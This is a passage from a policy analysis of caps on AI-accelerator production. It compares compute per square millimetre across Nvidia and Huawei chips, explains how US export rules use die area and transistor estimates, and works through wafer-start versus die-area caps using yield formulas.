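- Ratio of logic areas: 1,700 ÷ 800 = 2.1
- Lead per square millimetre: 6.75 ÷ 2.1 = 3.2
- Ratio of process densities: 143.7 ÷ 113.4 = 1.27
- Lead that neither area nor density explains: 3.2 ÷ 1.27 = 2.5

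The density of 143.7 MTr/mm² is WikiChip's value for TSMC's N4P, which stands in for the 4nm version that Nvidia uses. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the lead are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where area accounts for about 40 percent, process density for 12 percent and everything else for 48 percent.

Errors in the die areas would not change the unexplained factor much. It would be 2.9 if the B300's dies measured 800 mm² and the Ascend's were 10 percent larger than Epoch AI estimates, and 2.3 if the B300's dies measured 850 mm² and the Ascend's were 10 percent smaller.

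Density may explain even less than 12 percent, because the ratio of 1.27 compares the densest cells of both processes, and Nvidia's fast chips use many cells that are less dense. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on its 814 mm² die, an average of about 98 MTr/mm², which is below the calculated density of N+3.

Part of the unexplained factor comes from the number format. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the Ascend 950 is only twice as fast. At 8 bits the B300's lead shrinks from a factor of 6.75 to 4.5, and the unexplained factor shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7. Nvidia's extra 4-bit hardware therefore accounts for a factor of 1.5.

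The H100 provides a check on the remaining factor of 1.7, because its die has almost the same area as the two Ascend 950 dies combined and it gains nothing from 4-bit numbers. It has about twice the 950's TPP. Dividing by 1.21, the density ratio between N5 and N+3, leaves a factor of 1.6. So even without the 4-bit hardware, Nvidia gets around 60 to 70 percent more compute per square millimetre than the difference in density explains.

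Epoch AI attributes the B300's lead to area, density and a group of other causes: the design of the matrix units, clock speed, the power budget and the paths that carry data to the units. It does not estimate how much each contributes. Clock speed and power depend partly on the process, as the comparison with Apple's core suggests, so SMIC's disadvantage may be larger than the density ratio implies. But Huawei chose to emphasise vector processing in the 950, and a different Huawei design on N+3 could have a higher TPP. The figure of 800 mm² excludes the Ascend's separate input/output dies, whereas the B300 has its input/output circuits on the compute dies. Counting the Ascend's input/output dies would widen Nvidia's lead per square millimetre.

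Negotiators could try to correct a cap for differences between factories by assigning each process a node weight, a factor that converts its square millimetres into a common unit. Based on density, a square millimetre of the B300's process would count as 1.27 square millimetres of N+3. Based on the compute these two chips deliver, it would count as 2.1 at 8 bits or 3.2 at 4 bits. The density weight would leave Nvidia with far more compute for the same weighted area. The compute-based weights would match these two chips but could be wrong once either company released a new design.

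### Different results from the same node class

Designs made on similar processes can differ widely in compute per square millimetre. TSMC made both Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's original Ascend 910 on 7nm-class processes. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm², or 6.0 per mm², while the Ascend 910 has a TPP of 5,120 on 456 mm², or 11.2 per mm², almost twice as much. Density accounts for only a small part of the difference, because TSMC rated the Ascend 910's N7+ process only about 20 percent denser than the A100's N7.

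Design differences explain most of the Ascend 910's advantage over the A100 in peak speed per square millimetre. Huawei put the input/output circuits on a separate die, made on an older 16nm process. Nvidia kept them on the main die, which also has circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. Nvidia also switches off some of the cores on every A100 it sells, but their area still counts towards the die's total. CSET notes that Huawei claimed performance similar to the A100's on paper, but that the Ascend 910 fell short in practice.

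Huawei's next design, the Ascend 910B, has a 25 percent higher TPP than the 910 but a 46 percent larger die, so its TPP per mm² is 14 percent lower. Its fastest version has 25 active cores, compared with 32 in the 910. CSET suggested that SMIC's low yields might have forced Huawei to switch cores off, or that Huawei might have removed cores to make the die smaller. CSET calculated that removing six cores with no other changes would have reduced the die to about 422 mm². The measured die turned out to be much larger, and Tom's Hardware reports that it appears to have 25 cores in total.

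Some of the additional area went to memory, as Huawei increased the large shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes. Ahmad and Wagner report that a 128-kilobyte cache block on N+2 takes up 0.0477 mm² in a Huawei phone chip. At that density, the extra 160 megabytes would need about 61 mm², almost a third of the growth in die area. A larger cache does not raise TPP, but it keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data, so the chip runs closer to its peak speed in practice.

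The 910B's higher TPP is also partly due to a change in how Huawei counts operations. CSET attributes half of the increase of 80 trillion operations per second to a faster clock and a quarter to a second vector unit in each core. The last quarter arose because Huawei began to count the vector units' operations, which it had left out for the 910. If they were included, the 910 would reach 340 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 11.9 per mm². The 910B's TPP per mm² would then be 19 percent lower than the 910's, not 14 percent.

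Chips with the same die design can differ in compute. Huawei offers the Ascend 950 with 36, 32 or 28 active cores, and chip makers commonly switch off defective cores so they can still sell the die. Huawei rates an air-cooled server with eight 950s at 6,430 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 800 trillion per chip, which matches the 28-core version. It rates its larger liquid-cooled system at up to a million trillion operations per second from 1,024 chips, or nearly 1,000 trillion each. The available power does not explain the difference. The air-cooled server draws up to 14.5 kW, or 1.8 kW per accelerator including processors and fans, while the liquid-cooled cabinet has a 100 kW supply for 64 accelerators, or about 1.6 kW each. Both versions would count as 800 mm² under an area cap, but the 28-core version has a TPP of only about 8 per mm².

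## How US export rules already use die area

US export rules first used die area in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its controls on AI chips. The revised rules divide a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by its die area to get its performance density, but they do not limit area itself. In January 2025 the agency used area again, to help foundries estimate how many transistors a customer's chip would contain. Chip makers have strong commercial reasons to look for weak points in such rules, so the US experience gives some idea of how designers might respond to an area cap.

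### Performance density

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to send China a chip that combined the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. It therefore replaced link speed with performance density as a criterion, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The agency also made the change to simplify the calculation, although in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it disagreed with a commenter who thought that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule.

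The definition is short:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

Applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made on a process that uses non-planar transistors. Memory dies do not count. Non-planar transistors have fins or similar raised structures, and practically all logic processes from the 16nm generation onwards use them, while older processes use flat transistors.

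The strictest controls apply to chips in category 3A090.a. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), a chip belongs there if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters have to notify the agency before they ship chips in this "grey zone".

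The density test makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could link four of them to replace one H100. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, more than three times the threshold. To avoid the density test, the designer would have to cut the H100 into at least ten pieces of about 80 mm², each with a TPP below 1,600. Every piece would then need its own memory and links, which would make the system expensive.

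### How the H20 stayed below the thresholds

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 revision. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled or slowed down. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion at 16 bits. Sparsity speed-ups do not count, because the regulation takes the values for dense matrices, as a copy from the customs and logistics firm GOMSA (2026) confirms. The calculation is therefore:

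- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

Both results are slightly below the lower tier, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. With the same TPP on a 740 mm² die, the H20 would have reached a density of 3.2 and needed prior notification. On a 400 mm² die, it would have reached 5.92 and needed a licence. Most of the H20's silicon thus added nothing to its peak speed but helped Nvidia by lowering its performance density.

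The thresholds together determine how much TPP a designer can put on a given area without entering either tier:

| Applicable die area (mm²) | TPP must stay below | Threshold that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | Lowest TPP in either tier |
| 600 | 1,920 | Density of 3.2 |
| 814 | 2,400 | TPP of 2,400 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | Density of 1.6 |
| 3,000 or more | 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 |

Adding silicon never lowers the permitted TPP and often raises it. To double the H20's speed without entering the lower tier, a designer would need about 3,000 mm² of logic silicon, nearly four dies of the H20's size. The extra dies could sit idle, since the definition doesn't require the counted circuits to be used.

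The rule limits this kind of padding. Die area from old planar processes does not count, so a designer cannot lower a fast chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap 28nm die. A die from a 16nm-class process does count, though, and costs much less per square millimetre than one from a leading process. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its area, so padding does not help. The agency also reserved some discretion over chips below the density threshold. Mondaq reports that those that "contravene the original intention of the rule" may fall into the grey zone and face licence requirements later.

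The main problem with the H20 turned out to be its memory bandwidth, which neither TPP nor die area measures. The chip reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the original H100, and memory bandwidth often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 still passed the performance density test.

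### Estimating transistors from area

The foundry rule of January 2025 is aimed at customers who lie to foundries. It came after dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo were found in Huawei's accelerators. Foundries were already supposed to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as probably needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that this threshold was too high, because chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance.

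Huawei's original Ascend 910 shows that the agency's concern was reasonable. TSMC's N7+ process fits roughly 109 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the chip's 456 mm² compute die holds at most about 50 billion, yet the chip has a TPP of 5,120. A foundry that made only this die and left the packaging to another company might have seen no reason to ask questions.

Under the 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip from a 16/14nm process or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

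- The designer is trustworthy. The agency listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Cerebras. It also accepted "authorized" designers, with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, whose orders the foundry reports every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
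- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

Nobody has to count transistors for this. The rule contains a formula for estimating them:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density here means the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, regardless of how many the designer used. By this measure the H100 would have 112 billion transistors (814 mm² × 137.6 million per mm²), although it has only 80 billion. This overestimate is deliberate or at least convenient, since a foundry can calculate the figure without studying the design.

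Suppose an unlisted company orders a 200 mm² die on TSMC's N5. At 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre, the die counts as 27.5 billion transistors. If the finished package holds one such die, TSMC can attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it holds two, the count is 55 billion and the presumption still applies, because the limit covers the whole package.

The result depends on which density figure is used. At the 171 million transistors per square millimeter that analysts once used for N5, the same die would count as 34 billion transistors and fail. At the 92 million that Angstronomics calculated for N5's faster cells, it would count as 18 billion. The rule's wording suggests using the densest cells, but its explanation doesn't give a density formula such as Bohr's.

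The 30-billion-transistor threshold amounts to an area limit that depends on the process node. It allows 331 mm² of logic silicon per package on N7, 218 mm² on N5 and 139 mm² on N3E, so a square millimetre of N3E counts 2.4 times as much as one of N7. US rules therefore already weight die area by transistor density, but regulators use this weighting to classify individual chips, not to add up total production.

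This weight doesn't account for how designers use the transistors, the same weakness that appeared in the comparison of the B300 with the Ascend 950. The table below applies the formula to five accelerators, then scales each design's TPP proportionally to 30 billion estimated transistors.

| Chip | TPP | Estimated transistors (billions) | TPP per 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 75 | 2,000 |
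| Huawei Ascend 910 | 5,120 | 50 | 3,100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 112 | 4,200 |
| Nvidia B300 (at 4 bits) | 54,000 | 244 | 6,600 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 381 | 11,000 |

An H100 scaled down to just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP just below 4,800, so the transistor threshold suited the chips of its time. A scaled-down Rubin could have more than twice that TPP and still be estimated at fewer than 30 billion transistors. Scaling down in proportion somewhat overstates the TPP of small chips, because some circuits do not shrink with the die, and the separate input/output dies of Rubin and the Ascend 910 would add to the transistor count. Even so, the TPP possible below the threshold has clearly risen. The scaled-down Rubin would still need an export licence because its TPP is above 4,800, but the transistor estimate would not alert the foundry.

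Lowering the transistor limit would not solve the problem. To catch a Rubin-like design at a TPP of 4,800, the limit would have to be about 13 billion transistors, close to the 11.8 billion of Apple's A14 phone chip of 2020. HBM helps to distinguish AI chips from phone and laptop chips, which do not use it. The 2025 rule keeps the limit at 30 billion transistors for packages with HBM, but raises it for packages without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the rule's explanation gives no figure for 2028).

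The agency also controls HBM as a product under an earlier rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack or its package.

Adding silicon to a chip helps it pass the density rule by lowering its performance density, but can trigger the foundry rule's presumption by raising its estimated transistor count. Nvidia can ignore the transistor count because it is an approved designer. An unlisted company that padded its chip to the H20's size would reach 112 billion transistors and trigger the presumption. It could avoid this by keeping the chip at 218 mm² on N5, but then its TPP would have to stay below 1,600 to escape the density test.

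### The rules in December 2026

Two newer rules use TPP and leave out area. In January 2026 the agency began reviewing licence applications for some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and it has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20. Keeping the H20 below the density thresholds is therefore much less useful than it was.

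The 2026 policy also caps quantity. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap is measured in individual chips and applied separately to each model. The conditions require an independent laboratory to review each shipment before it leaves the United States.

An interim rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New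 Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) specifies that these include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

For export licence applications, the regulations already define aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all chips, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows. Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, consistent with the roughly 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. Those H100s contain about 617,000 mm² of logic silicon. Reaching the same TPP with Rubin would take 86 chips and about 146,000 mm². Unlike the TPP threshold, a threshold in square millimetres would have had to change between these two generations.

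The November rule also makes the transistor estimate less important. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer use the 30-billion-transistor attestation for designers in China, in several other groups of countries on US control lists, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers generally need approved or authorised status, which companies headquartered in China cannot get. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorised either and face immediate disruption unless the agency has already approved them.

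Area still matters in the remaining cases, because the estimate is available to designers in countries that the US government neither trusts by default nor restricts. PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026) reports that the deadline for designers to apply for approval has been extended to 31 December 2026. Use of the estimate may grow slightly after that date, because designers who do not apply will lose their authorised status and need another way to overcome the presumption.

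Performance density also still determines whether a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 is a 3A090 chip. The National Law Review's summary mentions no change to those thresholds. The data-centre provision covers 3A090 chips, so a designer can still take a chip in that range out of the provision's scope by adding die area. Area does not affect the classification of chips with a TPP above 4,800, which include all leading accelerators. The monthly reports that the November rule requires for some shipments include each product's TPP and quantity, but not its die area.

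### Dividing by area and capping area

An area cap would reverse the incentive that led to the H20, which leaves most of its die idle. A chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 could have the H20's area of 814 mm², or only 122 mm² if it matched the H100's compute per square millimetre. Under the density rule, the larger chip is free of controls and the smaller one needs a licence. Under a cap of one million square millimetres, a producer could make about 1,230 of the larger chips, with a combined TPP of 2.9 million, or about 8,200 of the smaller ones, with a combined TPP of 19.4 million.

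Negotiators could not simply copy the definition of applicable die area into a cap on die area. The definition leaves out planar dies, which makes the density rule stricter because dividing by a smaller area gives a higher score. The same exclusion would loosen a cap, since a designer could move memory or input/output circuits to planar dies that do not count and fill the permitted area with arithmetic units. Ignoring idle circuits would also make the density rule stricter, but in a cap it would encourage producers to declare circuits idle and switch them on later.

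A cap would also reverse the incentive to misreport die area, since a company gains by overstating it to pass the density test but would gain by understating it to stay under a cap. An inspector comparing the two sets of documents should therefore expect die area to be overstated in export paperwork and understated in declarations under the cap.

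## Wafer starts, yield and good die area

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². With dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C or Ascend 950, only about a fifth to just over half of that area becomes good die area at plausible defect densities. A cap on wafer starts and a cap on die area therefore limit quite different quantities.

### From wafer to good die

Gross wafer starts include the few wafers that break or fail partway through production. Gross dies are all the complete dies on the finished wafers, and good dies are those that pass testing.

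A common approximation gives the number of gross dies:

gross dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second removes the incomplete dies along the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For Huawei's two die sizes:

- Ascend 910C, 665 mm²: 106.3 − 25.8, or about 80 dies with a total area of 53,200 mm²
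- Ascend 950, 400 mm²: 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies with a total area of 57,200 mm²

The approximation ignores the dies' actual shape and the narrow strips between them that the saw removes. Leaving out a 3 mm rim, as Epoch AI does, lowers both counts by 4 to 5 percent. Smaller dies fit the round edge better, so the 950 has 7.5 percent more gross die area per wafer than the 910C.

### Three yield formulas

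The simplest yield formula comes from the Poisson distribution:

yield = e^(−A × D)

If defects fall independently of each other and at the same average rate everywhere, the probability that a die has no fatal defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The 910C's die has an area of 6.65 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², it has 0.665 fatal defects on average, so its yield is e^(−0.665), or 51 percent.

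In real fabs, defects tend to cluster, for instance because one machine sheds particles or because the edge of the wafer is harder to process. Some dies then have several defects while others escape, and more dies work than the Poisson formula predicts for the same average. Bernard Murphy, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, allowed for this in 1964 by letting the defect density vary from die to die. If it follows a triangular distribution between zero and twice the average, the formula becomes:

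yield = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

The negative binomial formula has an adjustable parameter for clustering, α:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

The negative binomial yield formula follows from a gamma distribution of defect densities, which can have a long tail of very high densities. A small α means that defects are strongly clustered. With a very large α, the formula gives the same results as Poisson's, and with an α of about 6 its results are close to Murphy's. The table uses an α of 2.

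| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield (Poisson) | Yield (Murphy) | Yield (negative binomial) | Good die area per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 0.1 | 51% | 53% | 56% | 27,400–30,000 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 0.2 | 26% | 31% | 36% | 14,100–19,200 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 0.1 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 38,300–39,700 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 0.2 | 45% | 47% | 51% | 25,700–29,200 mm² |

At 0.1 defects per cm², a wafer of the smaller dies gives 33 to 40 percent more good die area than a wafer of the larger ones, and at 0.2 defects per cm², 52 to 83 percent more. This supports Epoch AI's guess that Huawei shrank its dies to improve yield.

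A process's yield is hard to interpret without the die size. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* relays a claim that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. By the Poisson formula, SMIC would have at least 0.17 more defects per cm² than TSMC if the claim refers to 665 mm² dies, and at least 0.80 more if it refers to 137 mm² phone chips.

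The choice of formula matters most when an analyst infers the yield of a large die from that of a small one. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and calculates that an 800 mm² die would yield 12 percent at the same defect density. This is the Poisson result for 0.26 defects per cm². Starting from the same 70 percent, Murphy's formula gives 17 percent and the negative binomial formula gives 22 percent. Even an analyst who knew the phone chip's yield exactly could therefore be wrong about the larger die's yield by a factor of nearly two.

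### Published estimates for Ascend

Most public yield figures for Chinese accelerators are second-hand. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* repeats a Financial Times report and older press reports. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, repeats an estimate by an analyst at the bank Mizuho that first appeared on Wccftech. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* draws on a snippet of a bank report that someone posted on social media. For comparison, the table includes Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC's N+2 process, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

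| Date | Product | Yield | Origin | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Press reports, via Tsai and Li | 0.10 |
| September 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | Press reports, via Tsai and Li | 0.24 |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | nearly 40% | Financial Times, from unnamed industry sources, via Tsai and Li | 0.14 |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910C | about 30% | Mizuho estimate, via TechNode | 0.18 |
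| End of 2025 | SMIC's AI chips, mainly Ascend | 30% | Morgan Stanley forecast, via Wccftech | 0.18 |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | about 20% | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Not calculated |

The last column applies the Poisson formula to a 665 mm² die and treats each figure as a die yield.

None of these figures is a measurement that an outsider could check. The Financial Times figure probably comes closest, because people in the industry may have seen test results. Mizuho and Morgan Stanley needed a yield to forecast shipments and revenue, so their figures are assumptions or at best informed estimates.

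SemiAnalysis also assumed yields when it modelled SMIC's output in September 2025. Patel and colleagues call these yields conservative and lower than those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung. They write that SMIC needs as little as a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, to make more than a million Ascend dies. If they mean a million dies a year, a tenth of that capacity would be 54,000 wafers a year with 4.3 million gross dies, so the yield they assumed must be above roughly 23 percent.

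The two figures from September 2024 are hard to reconcile. The 910C contains two dies of the kind used in the 910B, so both products should have the same die yield, yet the reports gave 50 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. The lower figure may describe finished chips. If half of all dies work and they are packaged without testing, both dies in a pair work a quarter of the time, and a packaging yield of 80 percent would reduce that to 20 percent. But manufacturers normally test dies before packaging, so the match may be a coincidence. Figures for finished 910Cs could also mix dies from two foundries, since many of the dies came from TSMC.

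Reports on the Ascend 950 in 2026 are vaguer about yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says that SMIC's 7nm-class processes produce substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, but gives no percentage. After SMIC had begun production on N+3, TrendForce, a market research firm, still described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding advanced Chinese process. The 950's dies are made on N+3, so their defect density is probably higher than the 910C's. Smaller dies partly offset this. By the Poisson formula, a 400 mm² die has the same yield as a 665 mm² die at 1.66 times the defect density, so Huawei could have moved to a considerably less mature process without losing a larger share of its dies.

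### Partly defective dies

Most Ascend 910B and 910C chips ship with some compute units disabled because of poor yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

How many dies this saves depends on how much of the die consists of repeated units. Suppose cores cover 40 percent of a 665 mm² die, as they did in the original Ascend 910, and the manufacturer accepts dies with a few dead cores. A defect then ruins the die only if it hits the other 60 percent. At 0.2 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives 26 percent of dies with no defect at all, but the manufacturer can sell e^(−0.6 × 1.33), or 45 percent. Both numbers are correct yields for the same wafer. (Wafer-scale processors depend on the same tolerance for defects, on a much larger scale.)

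This ambiguity affects the published figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* covers a report that four out of five Ascend 910B processors were defective, but describes the meaning of that claim as unclear. It considers a total yield as low as 20 percent unlikely, because production would then make no financial sense. The 80 percent of Cambricon dies that fail include some that only miss their frequency or voltage targets, and the company may be able to use a few of these in lesser products.

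Good die area has the same weakness, because "good" depends on the test that a producer applies. A treaty would have to count the full area of every die that ends up in a product, regardless of how many cores are active.

### Packaging losses and production time

Manufacturers lose more silicon in packaging, after the dies have passed their tests. According to Tom's Hardware, industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 percent of Huawei's 910C chips survive advanced packaging. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent in its estimate of Huawei's memory stockpile, compared with at least 95 percent for TSMC's mature packaging process.

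Taking the Financial Times yield of 40 percent and the CSIS packaging figure, one wafer of 910C dies shrinks as follows:

- Wafer surface: 70,686 mm²
- 80 gross dies: 53,200 mm²
- 32 good dies: 21,280 mm²
- 12 finished accelerators with 24 dies: 15,960 mm²

Less than a quarter of the wafer ends up in working accelerators.

Good dies can also sit in inventory for lack of other components. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make roughly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They estimated that Huawei would ship only 805,000 accelerators that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs, because it lacked HBM. Those accelerators contain about 1.5 million dies, some made by TSMC. Even if a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed only about 1.9 million dies, so by this estimate at least half a million would have been left over.

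JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. At the 7,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley forecasts, SMIC and its packaging partners would have 56,000 wafers' worth of silicon in progress at any time, compared with 21,000 if production took as long as it does at TSMC.

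Ignoring these delays leads to large errors while capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI made two timing corrections when it estimated how many accelerators Huawei could build with Chinese-made HBM. It treated the memory wafer capacity reported for each year as the rate reached by year-end, and it allowed five months between a memory wafer's start and the finished accelerator. Together, the corrections cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

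### A wafer-start cap or an area cap

Suppose two states both make 665 mm² accelerator dies, one with 0.1 defects per cm² and the other with 0.2. By the Poisson formula, a cap of 10,000 wafer starts would let the first state make 274 million mm² of good die area and the second only 141 million. The first state would reach a cap of 200 million mm² of good die area with 7,300 wafers, and the second with 14,200.

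The wafer-start cap counts every failed die against its producer, even though failed dies do no computing. A state with immature fabs would probably object, since the cap would widen its existing disadvantage. However, the cap is simple to apply because it requires only a count of wafers entering production. Wafers at advanced fabs have a standard size, so whoever counts them does not need to know the die size or see test results.

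This number also gives an upper limit on output at any yield. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size, so they probably meant millions per year.

Published wafer counts are too coarse for a cap. SMIC reported shipping 2.9 million wafers in 8-inch equivalents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That equals about 1.3 million 300 mm wafers across all of its processes. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, which would be only about 14 percent of that total. Shipments also exclude scrapped wafers and reflect starts from months earlier. A cap would need the fab's own records for each production line, and an inspector would have to verify them.

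Fabs start some wafers to adjust their machines or develop the next process, and few of these experimental wafers become products. If the cap exempts them, a producer could label ordinary production as experimental. But counting them means that each experiment reduces the number of wafers the producer can start for products, and a state that is still developing its processes loses the most.

#### What a wafer-start cap rewards

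Under a wafer-start cap, a producer can still raise its output by getting more good silicon from each wafer. If the state with 0.2 defects per cm² switched from 665 mm² to 400 mm² dies, its 10,000 wafers would give 257 million mm² of good die area, almost as much as the other state gets with the larger dies. It could also sell more partly defective dies, which raised yield from 26 to 45 percent in the example above.

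Defect density usually falls as a process matures. If the press figures for the 910C are right and comparable, its yield doubled between September 2024 and February 2025, so the same number of wafers would have produced twice the good die area. Because yield cannot exceed 100 percent, a producer at 30 percent can multiply its output by at most 3.3 with the same wafers, and one at 70 percent by at most 1.4. A wafer-start cap based on current yields would therefore leave the less advanced producer much more room to grow without violating the cap. The advantage the cap initially gives the mature producer would shrink over time.

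#### What an area cap rewards

An area cap removes these gains, because a producer that gets more good dies per wafer reaches the cap sooner. A producer with low yields can start more wafers to compensate, if it has the fab capacity. Smaller dies would still save money but would no longer increase the permitted area.

However, a producer at its limit would have reason to be more selective. A die with dead cores uses as much of the allowance as a perfect one, so the producer would do best to scrap partly defective dies and fill its allowance with fully working ones. In the earlier example, it would keep 26 percent of its dies instead of 45 percent and start about 70 percent more wafers to get the same good die area. The cap would then permit somewhat more compute than negotiators had expected from today's products.

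The more serious problem is that the producer holds the test data and gains by understating its yield. A fab that starts 7,000 wafers of 910C dies a month and declares a yield of 30 percent when the true figure is 40 percent would hide 672,000 good dies a year, enough for 336,000 accelerators before packaging losses. Public estimates could not expose the false declaration, because Mizuho and Morgan Stanley also estimated the yield at 30 percent.

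The producer also decides what counts as a pass. It could raise the required clock speed, record the slower dies as failures and use them later. This would be harder to prove than a false total, since the test records would be genuine.

Negotiators could put the burden of proof on the producer by having the cap count all gross dies and subtract only the failed ones that the producer hands over or destroys in front of an inspector. A producer that passed off working dies as failures would then lose them. At 7,000 wafers a month and a yield of 30 percent, the fab would have to hand over about 4.7 million dies a year. At the standard wafer thickness of 0.775 mm, these would take up only about 2.4 cubic metres. Secrecy is a more likely obstacle than volume, because Huawei would not want foreign inspectors to hold millions of its dies.

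This method would still need a wafer count to establish the number of gross dies. An area cap is therefore at least as hard to verify as a wafer-start cap, and a producer that hides wafers can evade both.

If the cap counts good dies at the die test, packaging failures use up some of the allowance. Huawei would lose about a quarter of its permitted area, compared with a few percent for a company that uses TSMC's mature packaging. Counting only the dies in finished accelerators would avoid this, but a producer could then stockpile loose dies without limit and package them after the cap expired. Since Huawei may already have had hundreds of thousands of spare dies in 2025, counting at the die test seems safer, perhaps with a credit for documented packaging failures.

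The two caps also differ in how they treat wafers started before the cap takes effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month before the US began enforcing the HBM controls it announced in December 2024. Chip makers facing a wafer-start cap would have a similar reason to start as many wafers as possible beforehand, and at SMIC's pace these wafers could supply new accelerators for about eight months after the deadline. An area cap would count the dies from most of these wafers, because they would be tested only after the cap took effect.

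## Who gains from an equal-area cap

Suppose the United States and China each agreed to produce no more than 10 million mm² of good logic area a year for AI accelerators. The allowances would be identical, but Chinese negotiators could object that American designers get more compute out of theirs. The objection has four premises:

1. Denser process nodes give more compute per square millimetre.
2. The gap between the two sides' nodes will last.
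3. Compute is what the two states care about.
4. The cap limits production on both sides.

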